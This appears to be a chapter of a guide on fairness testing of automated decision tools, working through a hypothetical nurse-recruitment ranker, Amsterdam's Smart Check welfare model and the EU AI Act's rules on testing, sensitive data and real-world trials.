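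The hospital can reverse most mistakes if it holds back rejection letters for two weeks and keeps a few interview slots free. If a check finds that the tool misread foreign diplomas, recruiters can still invite the affected nurses to interview. Every rejected applicant should also be able to ask for a second reading by a recruiter who has not seen the ranking.

Appeals will not reveal how common the errors are, because a nurse whom the tool ranked too low receives an ordinary rejection and has no reason to suspect a fault. The hospital therefore has to look for errors itself. If it finds one after the post has been filled, it could guarantee the nurse an interview for the next vacancy and pay for any loss she can show. It should set aside money for this before the pilot starts.

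The hospital could also limit applicants' exposure by starting with one department that has several similar vacancies, so that one faulty ranking does not take away an applicant's only chance. Leaving vulnerable people out of the pilot altogether protects them but produces no evidence about them, so they should stay excluded after release until another test has covered them.

A pilot also needs an end date, after which the tool is switched off unless someone decides to keep it on. Once staff rely on a system, switching it off feels like a loss, which biases the decision toward release. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* reported that Foodstuffs North Island kept using facial recognition in the 25 stores while evaluators were still assessing the results. European Union law sets rules on consent and time limits for some real-world tests.

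### The decision to release

The person who decides on release should have a file that someone outside the project could check. It should contain the dated test plan with any later changes, the exact version and settings tested, and the results of every stage by group, with the number of people and the confidence intervals. It should also list incidents, pauses, appeals, missing data and anything that wasn't tested, and record the release decision, who made it and why.

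American federal agencies face a comparable requirement for AI that could significantly affect the public. They must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and stop using it if it does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. A hospital could likewise publish a waiver for any test it skips.

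The table gives a default decision for each likely result.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every gap is within the limit, even at the unfavourable end of its confidence interval, and there is no sign that the tool widened it | Release and monitor |
| The gap exceeds the limit, but the baseline gap is larger | Extend the pilot to a fixed date while repairing the tool, since going back would harm more people |
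| The result for a small group is compatible with both no gap and a serious one | Release with restrictions, and set a date for a new decision |
| The ranking is fair, but the summaries demean some applicants | Release without the summaries |
| One group drops out before the tool scores anyone | Offer another way to apply, then test again |
| The tool widened a gap, and testers know why | Repair it, repeat the earlier tests and run a new pilot |
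| The tool widened a gap, and nobody can find the cause or repair it without opening another | Abandon it |

The third row will be the most common at a hospital of this size. Suppose a small group has 100 applicants in a year, and the pilot uses the tool for half of them and recruiters for the other half. If the tool selects 8 of its 50 and the recruiters select 10 of theirs, the tool's selection rate is 4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 points lower to 11 points higher.

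Because their groups were small, Grimon and Mills started by treating every effect within a wide range as equally likely, then used the data to calculate how probable each one was. For the hospital, this method gives about a 70% chance that the tool lowers the group's selection rate and a 45% chance that it lowers it by more than five points. These figures depend on the starting assumption, and evidence from matched cases or the silent trial could reasonably change them. But a 45% chance of serious harm is more useful than a p-value to someone deciding whether to release the tool.

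Given those odds, the hospital should not let the tool screen anyone out. Recruiters could draw up their shortlist first and use the tool only to suggest additions, if there are spare interview slots. This would limit the possible harm while the hospital collects more data. The restriction should apply to all applicants, because treating one ethnic group's applications differently would require recruiters to know who belongs to it and could be unlawful.

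Abandoning a tool is also right when the restrictions needed to make it safe remove the reason for having it. If recruiters still have to read every CV and a ranking saves them no time, the ranking only adds risk. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare application model after a pilot, despite having spent years on it.

### Retesting and monitoring after release

A release decision covers one version of a tool in one use. The New Zealand regulator took the same view of legality. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* limits the finding of compliance to the system as the stores ran it during the pilot, with the safeguards they had then. Later changes call for different tests:

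- For a new model version or new instructions, repeat the fixed test cases and the matched-case test, then run a short silent trial.
- For a new cut-off or a different number of places, recalculate each group's selection rate from stored scores.
- For a new upload form or file type, run a silent trial, because a change of file format was enough to disable the kidney model in Toronto.
- For a new screen layout or a new team of recruiters, repeat the decision experiment with planted errors.
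- For a new use, such as automatic rejection, or a new kind of applicant, write a new plan and start again.

A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can change it without the hospital noticing. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes, and the hospital can run its fixed cases every week to catch unannounced ones. If a safety fix, like the higher threshold in the supermarkets, cannot wait until the pilot ends, the hospital should make it, note the date and analyse the periods before and after it separately.

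Monitoring should cover each group's selection rate, the share of people who abandon their application, technical failures, successful appeals, and how often recruiters advance suitable applicants whom the tool ranked low. Reviewers should keep reading a random sample of the applications the tool did not recommend. The New Zealand regulator also expects Foodstuffs North Island to monitor how skin tone affects both the accuracy of identification and the way stores respond. This is sensible because staff can treat some customers more roughly than others even when an alert is accurate.

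The hospital should also keep the baseline process for a random tenth of its vacancies, at least for the first year. If every application went through the tool, nobody could tell whether a new gap came from the tool or from a change in who applies. Handling these vacancies also keeps recruiters used to working without the tool, in case the director of nursing has to switch it off.

Monitoring continues indefinitely, so false alarms will eventually occur. A monthly check at the 5% level, using only that month's data, will produce about two for each group over three years even if the tool is perfectly fair. The hospital should respond to each alarm by reading that month's applications and recording what it finds. Three alarms about the same group within six months would be a much stronger warning, because a fair tool has less than a 5% chance of producing such a cluster in three years.

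## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare application model

Amsterdam spent about four years on a model called Smart Check, which scored welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate. The project went through most of the stages described so far. The city disclosed the code, documents and several versions of the model, so outsiders can see where the tests did and didn't work.

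The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles for childcare benefits, and over six years wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned in 2021, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), Amsterdam mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid benefits has to repay the excess.

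The harm to look for in Smart Check was an unnecessary investigation, because a flag did not itself reject an application. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps after a flag: one enforcement officer checked whether the application really needed investigating, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the decision. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

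### Design: the records, the measure and the clients' council

Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, along with postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose a model that lets staff see how much each feature raised a score. Staff could not tell from this whether a feature such as the number of addresses was a proxy for nationality, so the city still had to compare the model's results across groups.

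The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that these judgements were also partly subjective. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, that selective checks on one group can uncover more violations in that group and so give a distorted picture of it. A model trained on the results of such checks can learn the distortion.

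The city chose the false positive share as its fairness measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group as a share of everyone in that group. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it considered it a measure of how efficiently the model makes predictions, not of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

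In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council objected to year of birth and other variables, and the team removed age and used fewer variables. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project altogether. "Everyone was against it," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate.

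The consultation improved the model, but it also led to an objection that no fairness test could settle, because even a perfectly even-handed model would have processed everyone's data to find a few irregular applications. The city accepted the changes to the variables but went ahead with the model against the main advice.

### Four verdicts on the first model

Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries, published these figures for the first version of the model.

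| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch figure ÷ Dutch figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, by amounts that vary considerably, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate because a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken.

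The figures also reveal how many applications in each group staff considered worth investigating. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion who should not be flagged, because the number of wrongly flagged people cancels out. This is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53.0%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40.3%, for the others. The underlying rates are what remains, 47.0% and 59.7%. For 1,000 people in each group, with rounding, this means:

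| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged | 470 | 597 |
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Should not be flagged | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |

Flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often partly because there were more cases to find among them. The wrongly flagged applicants also came from a smaller group of blameless people (403, compared with 530 among Dutch applicants), so each blameless non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrongly flagged.

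The different underlying rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Chouldechova's identity splits the ratio of the two false positive rates, 1.70, into three factors. The underlying rates contribute 1.67 and the false discovery rates 0.76. The remaining factor, 1.33, arises because the model flagged 59% of the non-Dutch cases that were worth investigating but only 44% of the Dutch ones.

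The city's chosen measure would have hidden part of this. If a repair had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to exactly 13.70%, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.70 ÷ 40.3), compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. The city could defend that result as an equal burden on the two groups, but a blameless individual might disagree.

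This conflict would probably have been much smaller in ordinary use. Underlying rates of 47% and 60% resemble those in the past investigations, not those among everyday applicants. If only about 7% of applications deserve investigation, the false positive share and the false positive rate are almost equal, because nearly everyone is blameless. The underlying rates also come from staff judgements about people the city had already chosen to investigate, so they are not evidence that non-Dutch applicants in general make more mistakes.

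### A test without consequences

The city next ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to a silent trial, but it used stored applications.

The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city compared these results with its caseworkers' record and found that the caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

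This was the most successful stage of the project because it exposed a large bias before it harmed anyone and measured the baseline process, which few organisations do. But because the experts re-examined only flagged applications, the test could not show whether the model was still more lenient with Dutch applicants.

### Reweighting the training data

The team tried to remove the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom staff had cleared, and less to the other two combinations. The invented example below uses a common formula, in which each combination's weight is the number of cases expected if nationality and verdict were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

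| | Past cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, cleared | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, cleared | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model. Scoring a new application doesn't require the applicant's nationality.

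After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

However, the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. The first model had already flagged blameless full-time parents more often than blameless non-parents, and that gap widened too. The city missed this problem because it had not checked whether applicants had children. It emerged only because the journalists asked for results on parenthood.

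When underlying rates differ, no useful model can make all the measures equal, but several gaps can still shrink at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. If the first model had wrongly flagged 141 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177, and rightly flagged 251 instead of 354, all four gaps in the first table would have been smaller. The model would also have missed more cases, which a city worried about needless investigations might accept.

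Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had a different objection to reweighting. He argued that a model that is fair to migrants on average can still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases are hard to detect. The earlier example of overlapping groups showed how an average can hide this kind of unfairness, but it is unknown whether Smart Check had this fault.

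The reweighted version would also have flagged some people whom the first version had passed over, and whose applications may not have been re-examined. Neither the city nor the journalists describe another silent trial between the repair and the pilot. One would have taken a few months and might have revealed the pilot's problems without exposing any applicants to them.

### The pilot

The city used the reweighted model on real applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports (the city's own pages give April as the start of the pilot). The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations, but the number rose. The applications it flagged were hardly more likely to warrant investigation than those caseworkers had picked.

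The city's evaluation was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to work better than the old method and to produce fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile, partly because of how the pilot was designed.

#### The lost baseline

During the pilot, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article, however, says that a human reviewed each application at the same time. The procedure in the register may explain the discrepancy, since an enforcement officer checked the flagged applications, but only after the model had labelled them. Because the officer was reviewing the model's advice, these checks don't provide an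 independent baseline.

The gap between women and men could therefore have come from the model or from that summer's applicants. Leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have helped distinguish between these explanations, though 800 applications in each half would have been too few to detect a modest difference.

The officers' judgements may also have affected the result. A flag counted as wrong if they found no reason to investigate. If they gave Dutch women the benefit of the doubt more readily than other applicants, more of the flags on Dutch women would count as wrong, and the model would look more biased against them than it was. Reviewers who knew neither the applicant's group nor the model's label could have reduced this problem.

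#### The cut-off

Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. That number means something different in the training data, where roughly half of the cases were worth investigating, than among ordinary applications, where caseworkers flagged about 7%. If the scores were accurate for the training data and only the mix of cases changed, the conversion is:

real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds in ordinary use ÷ odds in the training data)

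A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. The odds are about 1 in the training data but 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075, in ordinary use, so the real odds for that score are about 1.27 × 0.075, or 0.096, which is a probability of 9%. The cut-off would have had to be about 0.94 for a flag at that score to mean a 56% chance that an investigation was justified. The calculation is rough, because 7% is the share caseworkers flagged and nobody knows the true rate, but it shows how a model that works well on past investigations can flag far too many people in practice.

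Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was probably too low and considers this easy to fix. It finds the reversed bias harder to explain. But the two problems are connected, because a higher cut-off would have removed many of the flags and could have widened or narrowed the gaps between groups. The 22% gap applies only to the model at a cut-off of 0.56. The earlier test used ordinary applications, so a simple count of flags at that stage should have prompted concern about the cut-off.

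#### Could it have been chance?

The answer depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged, and the published percentages do not include that number. For an assumed 800 men and 800 women, the table shows how often a gap of 22% or more, in either direction, would appear if the model treated both alike.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
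| 5% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 16% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 3% |
| 30% | 36.6% | 0.5% |

If the model flagged a fifth of applicants and half of those flags were wrong, the second row would be closest, and chance would be a reasonable explanation. If it flagged 40% or more, as the first model did in the published figures, chance would be unlikely. The journalists also looked at eight characteristics, which makes a chance finding on at least one of them more likely, though three of the eight are age limits, which overlap.

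The word "reversal" also makes the change in the nationality gap sound larger than it was. Reweighting had already brought that gap close to zero, so a small change could have turned it against Dutch applicants. The change for women is harder to explain, because the reweighting did not target sex and the earlier test had shown a bias against men. Possible causes include a different mix of applicants, a side effect of the new weights, the reviewers' judgements and chance, but the pilot cannot separate them.

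### How far the journalists could check

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement is the first of its kind.

The arrangement depended on trust. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. A more serious weakness is that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but small gaps in the figures are not very reliable.

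The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not test de Zwart's concern about migrant women. The totals also grouped people by citizenship, so naturalised immigrants counted as Dutch. The nationality figures would therefore not show a bias against Dutch citizens with a migration background.

### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, said more cautiously that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The evidence better supports de Koning's statement. That uncertainty was still enough reason to stop using the model on applicants, particularly as the pilot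 had not shown the promised reduction in investigations.

De Koning wanted another 12 months or so to test and refine the model. Further silent trials could have answered many of the open questions without putting applicants at risk, but they would not have resolved the critics' objections. In a recommendation in early November, de Zwart had argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. He thought the city should instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that the council had merely been informed of the project, and only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and IJmker wondered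 whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was also uneasy, but because stopping the model meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found in its analysis to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city had required near-certainty that the model did not discriminate. Its caseworkers did not meet that standard, and no test of 1,600 applications could have shown that the model did.

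Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated, and added that the Participation Council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

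## What European Union law requires and permits at each stage

Amsterdam tested Smart Check voluntarily. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will make part of this testing compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education and access to essential services, so it covers the nurse-recruitment tool. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

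*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the start dates. The main duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The provisions on testing apply to the nurse tool in the following order.

| Stage | Provision | Who | Status | From |
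|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Identify risks, set measures and thresholds (Article 9) | Company | Required | 2 December 2027 |
| Development | Examine the data for bias (Article 10) | Company | Required | 2 December 2027 |
| Any stage | Use sensitive data to look for bias (Article 4a) | Company and hospital | Permitted | 27 July 2026 |
| Before release | Test the tool (Article 9) | Company | Required | 2 December 2027 |
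| Before release | Test it in real-world conditions (Article 60) | Company, alone or with the hospital | Permitted | 2 August 2026 |
| Before first use | Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Hospital, if it provides a public service | Required | 2 December 2027 |
| After release | Monitor the tool (Article 72) | Company | Required | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

Articles 60 and 72 have not been postponed, but the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk have. Article 72 can therefore have little effect before December 2027. It is less clear whether a company must already follow Article 60, which refers directly to the list in Annex III, so the cautious course is to follow it now.

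### What the provider must do before release

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system before release at the latest, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A dated test plan that states a fairness measure and the largest acceptable gap between groups would fit that description well.

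Article 9 doesn't name a fairness measure or a maximum gap, so a company could choose only measures by which its tool looks fair. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If hurried recruiters never open low-ranked CVs, the company may argue that the hospital is responsible.

*Article 10*, from the same European Commission text, covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take suitable measures against them. This matters especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, for example when an agency's decisions change the records it uses to train its next model. The data must also suit the place and people the provider intends the system for, so CVs from one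 country may not be enough for a hiring tool sold in another.

Article 10 requires a provider's data practices to cover its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A company that used medical costs as a measure of illness would have to record that assumption, and a reviewer could then challenge it. Article 10 would help less with the file-format fault in Toronto, which appeared only when live images reached the model.

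Neither article requires testing on real cases. Under Article 9, testing "may include" real-world conditions, so a company could try to comply using only benchmarks and matched cases.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

To compare ethnic groups, or to compare disabled and non-disabled applicants, testers need what European data protection law calls special categories of personal data. These also include data on religion and sexual orientation. They do not include sex, age or nationality, so testers can use that data under the ordinary rules.

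The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, added in 2026, extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. The amending regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can keep whole groups from using a public service.

The permission applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. The hospital would have to record why matched cases with invented CVs are not enough, for instance because they cannot show how the tool treats real foreign diplomas. It would also have to pseudonymise the data where possible, restrict and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes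 first.

The ban on sharing may cause the most trouble in practice. No other party may receive or access the data, so on a literal reading the hospital cannot send applicants' ethnicity to its supplier or to an outside auditor. It could instead run their analysis in-house and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. Hospitals that pool results to study a small group would also have to share only totals. For long-term monitoring, the hospital should keep each month's counts by group and delete the individual labels, taking care that very small counts do not identify anyone.

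Article 4a states that it does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that this leaves the decision to them. A hospital that deploys an AI system and never compares its results across ethnic groups does not breach Article 4a, though it could still breach anti-discrimination law.

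### The deployer's assessment and monitoring

*Article 27*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises compliance with the Act.

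A hospital could complete this assessment on paper, describing the risk to nurses trained abroad without running any CVs through the tool. It may also rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, or on one by the provider, who may know little about the hospital's applicants. The 2026 amendments let the hospital refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material, but this adds no evidence.

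*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities may exceed, whereas the duties of providers are fully harmonised. If so, a government could require its public hospitals to run a silent trial before first using a tool, but probably could not require the provider to run one before selling it.

After release, the provider is mainly responsible for monitoring the system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's definition of monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether the system needs correction. The definition does not mention results by group. Article 9 requires the provider to use this information in its risk assessment. The Commission had been due to issue a binding template for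 monitoring plans, but the amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The guidance could still recommend comparing results by group.

### Article 60, step by step

A company that wants to test an unreleased tool on real applicants has to meet all the conditions of Article 60, which the website RGPD reproduces in *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*. The hospital can take part in such a test but cannot start one alone unless it is the provider.

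1. Write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the market surveillance authority in the country of the test.
2. Wait for approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except where national law does not recognise approval by silence.
3. Register the test in the EU database. *Annex IX* lists the contents, such as contact details, a description of the system and a summary of the plan. Police and border systems go into a non-public section.
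4. Sign an agreement with the hospital on who does what, and appoint qualified people with the authority to oversee the test. A company based outside the EU also needs a legal representative inside it.
5. Obtain informed consent from the participants, and protect those who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.
6. Run the test for no longer than necessary, and for six months at most. The company can extend it by up to six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
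7. Make sure that staff can reverse or disregard the tool's output.
8. Let participants withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and delete their data if they ask.
9. Report serious incidents and limit the damage immediately. If that is impossible, suspend or end the test.
10. Tell the authority about any suspension and about the final outcome.

The provider remains liable under ordinary European and national law for any damage. The authority can demand information and inspect the test without notice.

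Registering a test does not make it public. Under Article 71(4) of the Act, only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the provider agrees to publish it. Article 60 does not require anyone to publish results either, so a company could find a serious gap between groups and drop its tool without other developers ever learning why.

Reversibility is also hard to guarantee in recruitment. The hospital can hold back rejection letters, but once another nurse has signed a contract, reversing the ranking doesn't give the rejected applicant the job.

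A discriminatory result may count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes a breach of European law that protects fundamental rights. But a gap in selection rates is not automatically a breach, and in a small test it may be due to chance. The Commission consulted on draft guidance about serious incidents in September 2025 but had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the test plan includes a stop rule, testers do not have to settle the legal question in the middle of a test.

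#### Consent and the exception for law enforcement

*Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024), reproduced by Springlex, requires the company to tell participants in clear language about the test's aims, expected duration and any inconvenience before they consent. According to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the company must also explain how to have an output reversed or disregarded, and give each participant a dated record of their consent. *Recital 141*, in the European Commission's edition, states that this consent is separate from consent under data protection law. The company therefore also needs a lawful basis for processing the CVs.

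Law enforcement may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people concerned, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. A silent trial can meet these conditions, but a pilot of a policing tool hardly can, since it could lead to someone being wrongly stopped. Deleting the data early also makes it harder for an outsider to recheck the results for bias.

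It is unclear whether a silent trial outside law enforcement needs consent. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, and a nurse whose CV is ranked in a silent trial might not count as a participant. But a trial that uses live applications before release does fit the definition of testing in real-world conditions. The company should ask the authority about consent when it submits its plan, rather than assume it can get a waiver like the one the Philadelphia hospital received from its ethics board.

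### What consent and deadlines do to the evidence

How much consent skews a sample depends on who refuses. Suppose the tool selects 20% of applicants in group A. In group B, it selects 20% of applicants with domestic diplomas and 10% of those with foreign diplomas. Suppose also that the applicants with foreign diplomas are warier of the test and consent half as often as those with domestic ones.

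| Group B | Domestic diploma | Foreign diploma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would be selected | 100 | 50 | 150 (15%) |
| Consent to the test | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Selected in the test | 80 | 20 | 100 (16.7%) |

The true gap between the groups is 5 percentage points, but the test measures 3.3. The company can correct the measurement by giving more weight to the participants with foreign diplomas, so that they again make up half of group B. The correction works only for characteristics that someone has recorded, and only if those who consented resemble those who refused.

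Comparing participants with applicants who refused would be a mistake for the same reason. The company should ask all applicants for consent first, then randomly assign the consenting applicants to the tool or the baseline process. Recruiters should not know who refused, because consent is not free if applicants fear that refusing will count against them.

Requiring consent would distort a test like Amsterdam's pilot even more. A city that screens benefit applications would probably not count as a law enforcement authority, so it would need applicants' consent. Those with something to hide have a reason to refuse. If they did, the model would score a group with fewer irregular applications, and its flags would be wrong more often than in ordinary use.

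The time limit makes it hard to detect gaps affecting small groups. Even if every applicant consented, finding a gap between selection rates of 20% and 15% for a group that makes up 5% of applicants would take about nine hospitals of this size for six months, or five for a year. The Colorado child-protection trial ran for 17 months, five months longer than the maximum Article 60 allows. Some outcomes also come too late to measure during the test. The nurse tool predicts a supervisor's rating after a year in the job, and no nurse selected during a six-month test will have one by the end. The company could perhaps keep collecting ratings after switching the tool off, if the plan and the consent form provided for it.

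There are still good reasons for these limits. Without a deadline, a company could call its product a test for years and put off the duties that come with release. Participants bear the risk of a faulty ranking, and those the tool ranks too low gain nothing in return. According to the recital, lawmakers wanted to speed up development while protecting people from the consequences of testing, so they required consent, time limits and reversible outputs. These conditions suit a pilot better than a silent trial, where incomplete consent mainly damages the evidence.

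The bigger weakness is that applicants can have more protection in a small test than in the general use that follows. A hospital that pilots a tool already on sale does not need consent under Article 61. Until December 2027 the gap is wider, because a company can sell the tool without meeting Articles 9 and 10, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. A company in a hurry may skip the test and release the tool, leaving its first customers to find the faults.

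### Regulatory sandboxes and the missing rules

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time before release. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which may include real-world testing. Since the 2026 amendments, the real-world testing plan has been part of the sandbox plan rather than a separate document. If the system processes personal data, the relevant data protection authority also takes part.

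The main attraction of sandboxes for fairness testing is that a company could ask the authority in advance whether its fairness measure, group labels and consent procedure are acceptable. But *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes participation as potentially very complex and challenging for providers, which is why the Act also offers a route outside sandboxes.

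Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. Under the adopted text, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, "may" also establish a European sandbox but does not have to. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless describes the European sandbox as a requirement. Under the Commission's proposal, as summarised in a Council of the EU document, the AI Office would have set one up from 2028.

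The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts, which are binding rules on points of detail, for both sandboxes and real-world testing plans. The amendments added sandbox governance to the subjects these acts must cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's overview of what the Commission had completed by late July 2026 includes neither set of rules. Until the rules on testing plans exist, a company has only the Act's one-sentence definition of a plan to work from.

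Some countries may not yet have an authority to receive the plan. By the time of the same overview, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given the Commission a final national contact point, and several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems. The 30-day rule, under which an authority's silence counts as approval, is little help where no authority has been appointed.

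### Wider access for regulated products

Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, but the 2026 amendments extended it to AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. The developer of a model like the one in Toronto could now use this route, although any testing rules in medical-device law still apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where equivalent product rules can replace some of the Act's requirements, possibly including those on risk management and data.

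Section B of Annex I covers products such as cars, trains and aircraft, and, since July 2026, machinery. The new Article 60a lets member states decide whether to allow real-world testing for these products. A country that allows it must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require the provider and the authority to agree on a plan. The Commission had argued that broader testing would benefit key European industries, such as car manufacturing.

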